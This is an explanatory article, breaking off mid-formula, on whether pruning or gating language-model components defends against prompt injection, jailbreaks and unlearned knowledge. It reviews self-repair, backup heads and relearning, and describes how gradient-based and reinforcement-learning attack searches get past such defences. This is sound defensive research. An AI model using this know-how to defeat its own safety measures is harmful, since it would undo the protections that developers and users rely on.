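# Can attackers get around components pruned from a language model?

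## What is removed from the model, and what can the attacker do?

Component-removal defences are meant to make a language model safer. A developer looks for the attention heads, neurons or individual weights that seem to produce an unwanted behaviour, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and deletes or silences them. The idea comes from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside. The defence may not hold up against someone who chooses inputs to defeat it, because transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, often keep working when parts are missing, and because a developer can test only a tiny share of the inputs an attacker might try.

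If a developer silences the attention heads through which a model picks up injected instructions, and the attacks in the test set almost vanish, what can an attacker who knows this still do? *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder change, giving every attention head a learned gate that turns its attention to untrusted text down (or, in a minority of heads, up). The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks with software tools, some of which return planted instructions. A fixed set of attacks on the model Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 23.1% of the time without the gates and 0.9% of the time with them. The team then attacked a second gated model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an automatic search that used the model's own gradients and that an AI system had tuned against the gates. That search succeeded on half of the test cases. The gates roughly tripled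 the computation the search needed, but the total was still only about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case on AgentDojo, which one data-centre GPU can do in minutes.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer of the network then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. For one token position it goes

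*z*ₗ = *z*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *z*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is what that layer's attention heads add and *m*ₗ is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds. The stream does no processing of its own. It carries what earlier layers wrote to the later layers that read it, and what one layer writes stays there unless another layer cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so deleting a head removes one term from a sum. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. After the last layer, the model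 rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this process on simple facts, with prompts that name a subject and a relation, such as the baseball player Honus Wagner and the sport he played. A component that helps here adds a vector that raises the logit of "baseball". The component's direct effect is how much this vector itself raises the logit. The vector also feeds into every later layer and may change what those layers add, and the total effect includes these changes as well. In the 7-billion-parameter model they examined, removing a component often lowered the logit by less than its direct effect, partly because later layers made up some of the loss, a response known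 as self-repair.

### Ablation and pruning

Researchers find out what a component does by ablating it, which means running the model with the component's output replaced and looking at what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that this removes only the part of the output that varies from input to input. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another, randomly drawn input.

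The choice of replacement matters because the replacement can itself harm the model. If the output of a head that supplies "baseball" is replaced with what it wrote for a tennis player, the model loses the information about Wagner and also receives false information about tennis. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first kind of damage deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing also includes cases where the replacement and the rest of the stream form a combination that later layers never received in training, which can happen even with a vector of zeros. To separate deletion from spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. On a task where the small model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, the loss caused by this constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of that caused by zero ablation, 33.0%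 of that caused by mean ablation, and 17.7% of that caused by resampling. Most of the harm measured under zero ablation on this task therefore came from the replacement itself.

Pruning removes components or weights permanently, or masks them whenever the model runs. It is usually a permanent form of zero ablation and has the same problem, which is that the information behind an unwanted behaviour may still be in the model after the behaviour disappears. A coding mistake when measuring which heads matter can also lead a defender to prune heads that have little to do with the behaviour. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of "zeroing a head" on a copying task, one applied before the layer mixes its heads together and one applied after, which is easy to write by accident. The importance scores from the two methods had almost no correlation (0.057),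 and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Turning a component down is also different from removing it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), scaling the output of selected heads, or nudging their attention, changed a model's compliance with harmful requests only weakly and erratically. Removing the top-ranked heads entirely reduced compliance much more and left benign behaviour mostly intact. So the gates of Shilov and colleagues, which are set for each head during training, are an imperfect stand-in for pruning, and results for one can't be assumed to hold for the other without testing.

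The smallest unit defenders can prune is a single weight. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of a model. They estimated how much less likely setting each weight to zero would make those answers, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss. They excluded weights that ordinary tasks also need, then set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Harmful compliance dropped sharply under the jailbreaks they tried.

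Orgad and colleagues present this pruning as a probe of how the model is organised. They say the pruned weights are necessary for the behaviour, not that they are the whole mechanism. Claims of this kind rest on averages over inputs that the researchers chose. Li and Janson make this dependence explicit by defining importance as an expected loss over a stated distribution of inputs. A defence has to meet a stricter standard, because the attacker chooses the inputs and has an incentive to choose ones outside that distribution.

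### What the defender wants gone

Component-removal defences have targeted three things. The first is indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats instructions planted in outside content as ones it should follow. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about roses, but a line on the page asks for a pancake recipe, and the assistant provides one. The second is jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and works against the intent of the model's developer. If the developer has trained the model never to write insults, a user who words a request so that the model mocks the user's haircut has jailbroken it. The third is dangerous knowledge, where the developer uses unlearning to try to remove the information itself. As a harmless example, if a model had successfully unlearned that Honus Wagner played baseball, no quiz, translation exercise or multiple-choice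 test would bring out that fact.

What pruning needs to remove depends on the target. An assistant should still give the pancake recipe when the user asks for it, so a defence against injection can't just delete the ability to follow that instruction. It has to act on where the instruction came from. Jailbreak defences can be blunter, because the developer doesn't want the model to give the harmful answer to anyone. But a model that stops giving the answer may still have the knowledge behind it. The pruned models of Orgad and colleagues could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was dangerous about them, and further training on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. That may be acceptable for a jailbreak defence against attackers who can only type prompts, but it would mean that unlearning had failed.

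### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only send text to the model and read the reply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only the generated text from those who also see the logits, which give a search much finer feedback. But the generated text is enough for an optimisation-based attack, which searches automatically for an input that maximises some score. One such method, RL-Hammer, trains a second language model to write injections and rewards it when the target model follows them. The best attackers that Shilov and colleagues trained this way succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 10% against the gated version.

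An attacker who has the model's weights, or those of a close relative, can also use gradients to find the text. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It looks for a suffix, a short string of tokens to append to a request, that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Formally, it minimises

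*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*t* | *x*, *s*)

where *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *t* the agreeing opening. The bet is that a model that has begun to comply will go on complying. Tokens are discrete, so the search can't slide smoothly downhill as ordinary training does. The gradient serves to predict which token swaps are likely to lower *L*, and the search then checks a sample of those swaps on the model itself. Nothing in *L* measures whether the rest of the answer is any use. That matters for pruned models in particular: those of Orgad and colleagues went back to refusing even when the attacker had already written the opening of a harmful answer for them. An attack that aims only at the opening could reach its target on such a model and still get nothing, and a better-aimed search might do more.

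Attackers don't always need gradient access to the exact target. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and found that the suffixes also worked on several commercial models of the time. Someone attacking a pruned model behind an interface might likewise start from the unpruned original, if its developer had released it. Search methods have also improved since 2023, so withstanding plain GCG is now weaker evidence that a defence works. GCG has more than thirty descendants, and in *Claudini* (2026) AI agents built on these to write search algorithms that beat them all. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after careful tuning.

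An attacker with more access, who runs the model themselves, can skip the tokens and adjust the input vectors (the embeddings) directly. This makes the search easier because vectors can change in small steps, but the vectors it finds may not correspond to anything a person could type. Attackers with the most access can alter activations, the numbers inside the running model, or change the weights. Orgad and colleagues tried changing the weights in two ways, by removing those that support refusal and by further training on harmful examples. Recovering a removed ability through further training is called relearning.

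The main question is whether text can get around pruned components, because text is all an attacker can supply to a model that runs on someone else's servers or reads someone else's web pages. This includes text found with the help of gradients. Attacks on embeddings, activations and weights are useful as stress tests. If adjusted input vectors bring a behaviour back, the pruned model can still produce it, though perhaps no text would trigger it. If they fail, that is evidence for the defence, provided the search was good. Relearning is harder to interpret, since training can teach an ability afresh as well as uncover it.

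### Counting successes and costs

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, as judged by a stated rule. Studies vary a lot in what they count as one attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a common version counts a goal as achieved if any of up to *K* responses passes. If each response has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴷ*, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises comparisons that set the best of 392 tries for one method against a single try for another. The two figures for the gates of Shilov and colleagues were also measured differently. The 0.9% is for fixed attacks on one model, while the 50% is for another model and counts a case as lost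 if any suffix found within the compute budget worked. On AgentDojo, the team had kept only cases where the fixed attack failed.

The rule for judging whether an attack succeeded can be just as misleading. In 2023 *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful when the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases, mostly refusals and apologies. When Orgad and colleagues also removed a pruned model's ability to refuse, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. The phrase rule would count this useless text as a success because it contains no refusal or apology. Orgad and colleagues instead used a classifier that rates a reply from 0 to 1 and gives low scores to replies without specific, usable content.

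Any fall in attack success has to be weighed against the utility loss, the amount by which the defence worsens the model's ordinary work. Pruning almost always causes some loss once it goes far enough. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) describes how Liu and colleagues pruned a face-recognition network to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. The first neurons they removed did nothing, the next carried the backdoor, and removing more made the network less accurate on normal faces. In language models, the loss can go unnoticed if it affects tasks that nobody thought to test. The gated Llama-3.3-70B scored about as well as the original on standard question-answering tests, but on AgentDyn, a second benchmark for agents, it completed 18.3% of tasks with no attack present, down from 33.7%. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models refused more harmless questions about personal finance.

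In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues describe a drawback of injection defences that attack success rate can't measure. These defences work largely by suppressing untrusted text, but some tasks require the model to preserve it. A translator that silently drops a planted sentence gets the same security score as one that translates it faithfully with the rest of the page.

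## What happens in a transformer when a component is removed?

The clearest case of a transformer working around missing parts comes from a simple task called indirect object identification (IOI). An example is predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified which attention heads perform this task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They found that the model could still do the task without the heads that seemed to matter most.

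### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences that they generated from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that one name has occurred twice. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from the repeated name. Three heads, called name movers, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

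To check that they hadn't missed any copies, the team removed all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, with averages over sentences that mention three unrelated names, so the replacement kept the sentence's grammar but not the identity of the names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and other heads were now writing the right name. The team took the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one copied the subjects of clauses.

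*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured in more detail how the backup heads take over. On the paper's sentences, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and ablating the three name movers lowered it by about 11%, to 2.29. "Mary" went from roughly 13 times as likely as "John" to roughly 10 times as likely. The combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

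A rise in the backups' direct effect doesn't prove that they kept the behaviour going, so Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct effect had grown, probably because other parts of the network reacted to the freeze. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate ablations combined. If the two groups had worked independently, the ratio would have been about 1. A defender who tests the groups separately would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

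Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit of 26 heads was complete. If it was, the isolated circuit and the full model should still perform about equally well after losing the same group of heads. Their performance was close when the team removed random groups or one type of head at a time. But when the team searched for the groups that produced the largest disagreement, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The search revealed that the circuit was an incomplete explanation, which the other tests had missed. An attacker searching over inputs could find similar failures in a defence that relies on such an explanation.

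### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had backup components because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used resample ablation, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with its outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer's direct effect changed on the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, its direct effect dropped to about zero and that of attention layer 20 grew well beyond its normal size. The direct effects of the other attention layers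 barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Several late MLPs also changed. They push the leading token's logit down in the intact model, and they pushed it down less after the ablation. Whether this should count as repair is debatable. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition already exists in the intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found neighbouring layers partly undoing each other during ordinary operation in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

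McGrath and colleagues repeated the measurement for every layer on 1,209 factual prompts. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit on average, so ablating a layer that added 1.0 to the logit of "baseball" would lower that logit by about 0.3.

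The 70% figure doesn't apply to the early or last layers. The last layers have few layers after them to compensate, and the early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, although removing one does a lot of damage through the layers that depend on it. The paper also gives a figure of 92% for layer 23, which is the share of variance explained, not the share of the effect restored. It means that the compensation at that layer closely tracked the size of the lost direct effect from prompt to prompt.

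Restoring part of a logit doesn't always bring a behaviour back. Any compensation in Orgad and colleagues' pruned models was too weak to undo the pruning on the jailbreaks they tried. In IOI, compensation was strong enough that the model would rarely have made a different choice. A defender needs to know whether the remaining logit is large enough to produce the behaviour, which depends on how large the margin was before the component was removed.

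### One head at a time, on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a cruder operation than most defenders have in mind, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on text from the models' general training data. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Output taken from an unrelated text will add roughly nothing, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If no later component reacted, the logit would fall by 0.5 as well. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the network has made up three fifths of the loss.

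Rushing and Nanda ran their main test on Pythia-1B, an open model, using a million tokens of The Pile, the text it was trained on. They ablated each head in turn and averaged the results. For many heads, the average logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. They saw the same pattern in models of other families and sizes, including GPT-2 and Llama. A typical head contributes much to only a few tokens, so they also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair there too, including some in Pythia-1B's last layer. No attention or MLP layer follows those heads, so their repair came from the rescaling of the stream before the final logits.

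Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for several heads in the smaller Pythia-410M. For heads that looked well repaired on average, the network compensated for almost none of the head's contribution on some tokens. On others it compensated for more than the head had contributed, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. In other cases, removing the head did more damage than losing its direct effect alone, because later components worked worse without its output. Rushing and Nanda say their data are inconsistent with any simple rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%".

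This variation is more troubling for a defender than a steady 70% would be, because a defender could measure a steady rate once and allow for it. When compensation varies this much between inputs, the average over a test set is a poor guide to how strong it can get, and an attacker would want the inputs where it is strongest. Nobody searched for such inputs in these experiments, so the worst case is unknown.

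The formula covers only what a head adds directly to the logit of the next token, which Rushing and Nanda count as a strong limitation of their work. A head that detects an instruction in a web page and passes the information on may have almost no direct effect, so the formula could miss another head taking over its role. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that some heads with indirect effects aren't repaired, such as induction heads and heads that carry information from the previous token. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token so that the model can predict what followed it last time.

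### When several heads already do the same job

A behaviour can also survive a removal because several components were already producing it, even if no later component changes what it does. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text, in cases where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training, such as a picture of a blue strawberry. Ablating a group of heads that favour the remembered answer often flipped the model's response. In Qwen-VL 7B, which had 21 such heads, 85.5% of the responses that the group ablation flipped could not be flipped by removing any single head. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Silencing one head as a defence might therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the model.

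In that study, ablating a single head still changed the logits by between 0.2 and 1.7. A defender who checked only the final answers would have dismissed heads that each contributed to the output.

Some models can do induction almost as well without their strongest induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gave models a block of random tokens twice and measured how much better they predicted the second copy. Mean-ablating the five heads with the strongest induction pattern removed only 4.7% of this improvement in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large. Other heads may already have been doing induction, in which case nothing needed repairing and the result is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads aren't repaired. In four other models, the top five heads did matter on their own.

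In GPT-2-large, removing the full community of heads that the study linked to induction eliminated the induction benefit, while removing random sets of heads of the same size eliminated 20% to 24% of it. But the community contained 184 of the model's 720 heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which means the probability of the correct next token typically fell by a factor of about 120. A defender can always eliminate a behaviour by removing enough of the model, but here doing so damaged the model far too much.

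### Deleting whole layers

Other researchers have removed whole layers, attention and MLP together, so that the residual stream bypasses them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the first layer was crucial, but that deleting any other single layer made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger test on GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting a layer, or swapping it with its neighbour, generally preserved between 72% and 95% of the model's predictions. The first layer was again an exception, and models with more layers held up better.

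None of this shows that other layers compensated for the removed ones. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simpler explanation. If a layer adds little to the residual stream compared with the stream's size, the next layer receives nearly the same input whether or not that layer ran, so there is little to compensate for. Gromov and colleagues based a pruning method on this idea. They found the block of consecutive layers whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, deleted it, and usually fine-tuned the model a little afterward.

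Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed roughly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing about 45% to 55% of the layers for the Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Fine-tuning helped only modestly on MMLU, so the models had most of this tolerance before any retraining. But scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, fell with any amount of pruning.

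Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing even one layer could sharply reduce scores on mathematics and programming in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The layer that mattered differed between models and tasks. The quality of news summaries mostly stayed about the same. To test whether small errors were building up over long calculations, the team gave a pruned Llama model 200 simple sums and checked only the first token of each answer. Accuracy still fell substantially, so the pruning had damaged arithmetic itself. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found sharp losses on GSM8K after middle or deep layers were removed from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

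Pruning affects multiple choice and arithmetic differently, so it is hard to say how it would affect an unwanted behaviour. A heavily pruned model might still pick a dangerous fact from four options but might not be able to work through a long technical procedure, though these studies tested neither.

### Recovering from a damaged input

Models also cope with damage to the text they receive. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted words from questions, replaced them, scrambled their letters or mixed in irrelevant sentences, and examined when five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters still gave the right answer. They also trained small attention-only transformers on only undamaged number sequences. The accuracy of these small models was still 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

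To find where in the network the recovery took place, Garg and Beck ran a damaged input and swapped in activations from the undamaged version at selected positions. In the first layer of the larger of the two small models, a swap at a damaged position changed the correct token's logit about 20 times as much as a swap at an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, swaps at undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Replacing activations at the damaged positions therefore helps only in the early layers.

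Garg and Beck treat a model's ability to make sense of garbled text as related to self-repair but distinct from it, since no part of the network is missing. In one experiment, however, they ablated four, six or all eight heads in a single layer of the small model, and accuracy on damaged sequences stayed close to its previous level. That result is averaged over the choice of layer, so one layer could still matter a great deal. Still, it suggests that the ability doesn't depend on a few heads that a defender could remove.

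### Recovery through further training

Self-repair happens within one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, and leaves the weights unchanged. Relearning changes the weights, so a pruned ability can come back even if nothing compensated for the loss at first.

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied the effect of pruning neurons from DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, after fine-tuning each to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. Lo, Cohen and Barez ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and pruned the top half. DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data.

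Before pruning, place-name neurons were most common in DistilBERT's last layer, where they made up 22% of the neurons. After retraining, they made up 9% of that layer and were most common two layers earlier, at 20%. The neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to something similar before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

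DistilBERT's fast recovery is less impressive because Lo and colleagues retrained it on the same task they had originally taught it, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes. The model may simply have learned much of the task again. In DistilGPT2, at least, the ranking didn't pick out the neurons on which the task most depended. Pruning its place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas pruning the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

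Retraining doesn't always restore the abilities a model loses to pruning. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems, using answers the unpruned model had written. Retraining raised the Llama model's score from 0.9% to 51.5% at best, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen recovered to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral to 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The researchers deliberately used a modest budget and don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

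Even if no attacker can reach the weights, the developer might retrain the model in a routine update after pruning, and Lo and colleagues warn that this could bring back unwanted concepts. The developer would therefore have to repeat the safety tests after every round of training.

### Which models and which inputs

Most of the evidence on individual heads comes from models that are small by current standards. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the largest models tested by Rushing and Nanda and by Gong and colleagues have about 7 or 8 billion. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped whole layers in models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, but skipping a layer doesn't show which heads would replace a head that a defender had pruned.

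A bigger gap is in the inputs tested. The experiments used template sentences, simple facts, exam questions and ordinary text, and they measured self-repair by the logit of one token. An attacker would choose the input and would want a whole answer. Wang and colleagues took a small step in this direction with the intact model. Knowing that the circuit depends on spotting the repeated name, they added a sentence that mentioned the other name a second time. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the original name instead, the figure was 0.4%. The team notes that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also couldn't fully explain the result, because the heads that normally steer attention away from the repeated name were now also attending to the second mention of the other name, which never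 occurs in the templates they had used to work out the circuit.

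## Why do other components compensate, and can they be found in advance?

A model trained without dropout never loses a component during training, so it has no obvious reason to learn to cope without one. Rushing and Nanda came to suspect that much self-repair is a by-product of ordinary computation, partly because one of its causes is simple arithmetic. They had at first assumed that models learned self-repair for its own sake.

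The reason for the compensation matters to a defender. If later components were already partly cancelling a head's output, removing the head affects the model less than the head's direct effect suggests, even though no other component has taken over its work. If another head can do the same work from the same text, the behaviour continues until the defender finds and removes that head too.

### Rescaling the residual stream

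Just before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number *S*, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If removing a head shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number *S*′, and everything still in the stream counts for more. For a head with no further layers after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE

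The first term is the boost to the token's existing logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, slightly magnified. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02 after the removal. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The self-repair is 0.19, nearly two fifths of the head's contribution, and it happens without any component changing its behavior.

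The stream tends to shrink when a head is ablated because the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. When a head strongly raises a token's logit, other components usually raise it too. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio *S*/*S*′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect on that logit had been positive. Since pruning is usually a zero ablation, a defender should expect rescaling to be strongest in a pruned model, although for some heads the type of ablation made little difference.

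Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for about 30%, which they describe in some places as a share of self-repair and in others as a share of the ablated head's direct effect, which is what they measured. They also counted values above 100% as 100% and values below zero as zero, so they note that the figure could partly mean that rescaling outweighed the direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat it as a sign that the rescaling effect is real, not as a precise measurement.

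Rescaling should worry a defender less than the other causes do. The final LayerNorm multiplies all the logits by essentially the same factor, so it can't return a token to first place once it has dropped to second. It only raises the probability of whichever token is leading.

### Components that cancel other components

Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the logit of "baseball", and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3, and the formula for self-repair counts the other 0.7 as repair. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's original behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

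McGrath and colleagues had seen this compensation in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to individual neurons. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired the most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons could account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active one made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer also changed a little, and many of those small changes cancelled each other out.

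Pruning the erasure neurons along with the head would be a mistake if those neurons only ever suppress the unwanted behaviour, because pruning them would remove that suppression. The neurons are also hard to identify. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Attention heads can also cancel earlier output. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) identified the main role of one such head in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared. In response, L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". To test this account, the team removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, and compared the model's predictions on general web text with those of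 the intact model. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the predictions.

In the IOI task, L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers have just raised it. When the name movers are ablated, L10H7 has much less to suppress. L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer together accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. This is erasure on a larger scale, and it explains how ordinary training could produce self-repair, since suppressing a mistaken copy improves the model's predictions even when no head is ablated. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

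The backup heads in IOI attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, whereas L10H7 attends more to a copied name and lowers its logit. When the name movers are removed, L10H7 suppresses "Mary" less and the backup heads copy "Mary" more. McDougall and colleagues expected the backups to be responding to the name movers' prediction of "Mary". But when they removed that part of the name movers' output from what the backups read, most of the backups behaved much as before, so they must be responding to something else in the output, which the team didn't identify.

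### Several heads that can do the same task

Neither rescaling nor cancellation explains why GPT-2 small has spare heads that can copy names. Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer and each layer updates it to reduce the error. Under this hypothesis, an early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first capable head does the task and writes a signal that it is complete. If that head is missing, a later head with the same ability responds to the first signal, which is still in the stream.

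Some evidence supports this. The IOI backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so backup isn't their only function. They start copying in IOI if they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it. This is the same as zero-ablating everything in between, so it's close to the original ablation experiment. Rushing and Nanda also found a head in GPT-2-medium that did less the more of its own output they added to its input, which would make sense if that output includes a signal that the task is complete.

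Other evidence points the other way, including the apparent lack of repair for induction and previous-token heads, which the model may always need. Some tasks take several heads working in sequence, as in the earlier steps of IOI, and repeating the whole sequence in later layers would use a lot of the model's capacity. If the hypothesis is right, compensation depends heavily on the task, so results on copying names are weak evidence of how many heads could take over following an injected instruction.

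Having found two mechanisms and a great deal of variation between tokens, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

### A dose instead of a switch

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that compensation has a single explanation. Later units respond to an earlier component in proportion to its signal, even in the intact model. An ablation changes that signal, and the later units respond as they always do. A researcher who compares the model only before and after the ablation mistakenly thinks that something has switched on.

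The experiments used four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to say whether a statement was true or false. Each statement had a partner of the opposite kind that differed in one detail. A pair might say that Honus Wagner played baseball and that he played tennis. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. The team didn't delete the core. They set its activation to chosen points on the line that runs through its value on the statement and its value on the partner:

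*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2)Δ

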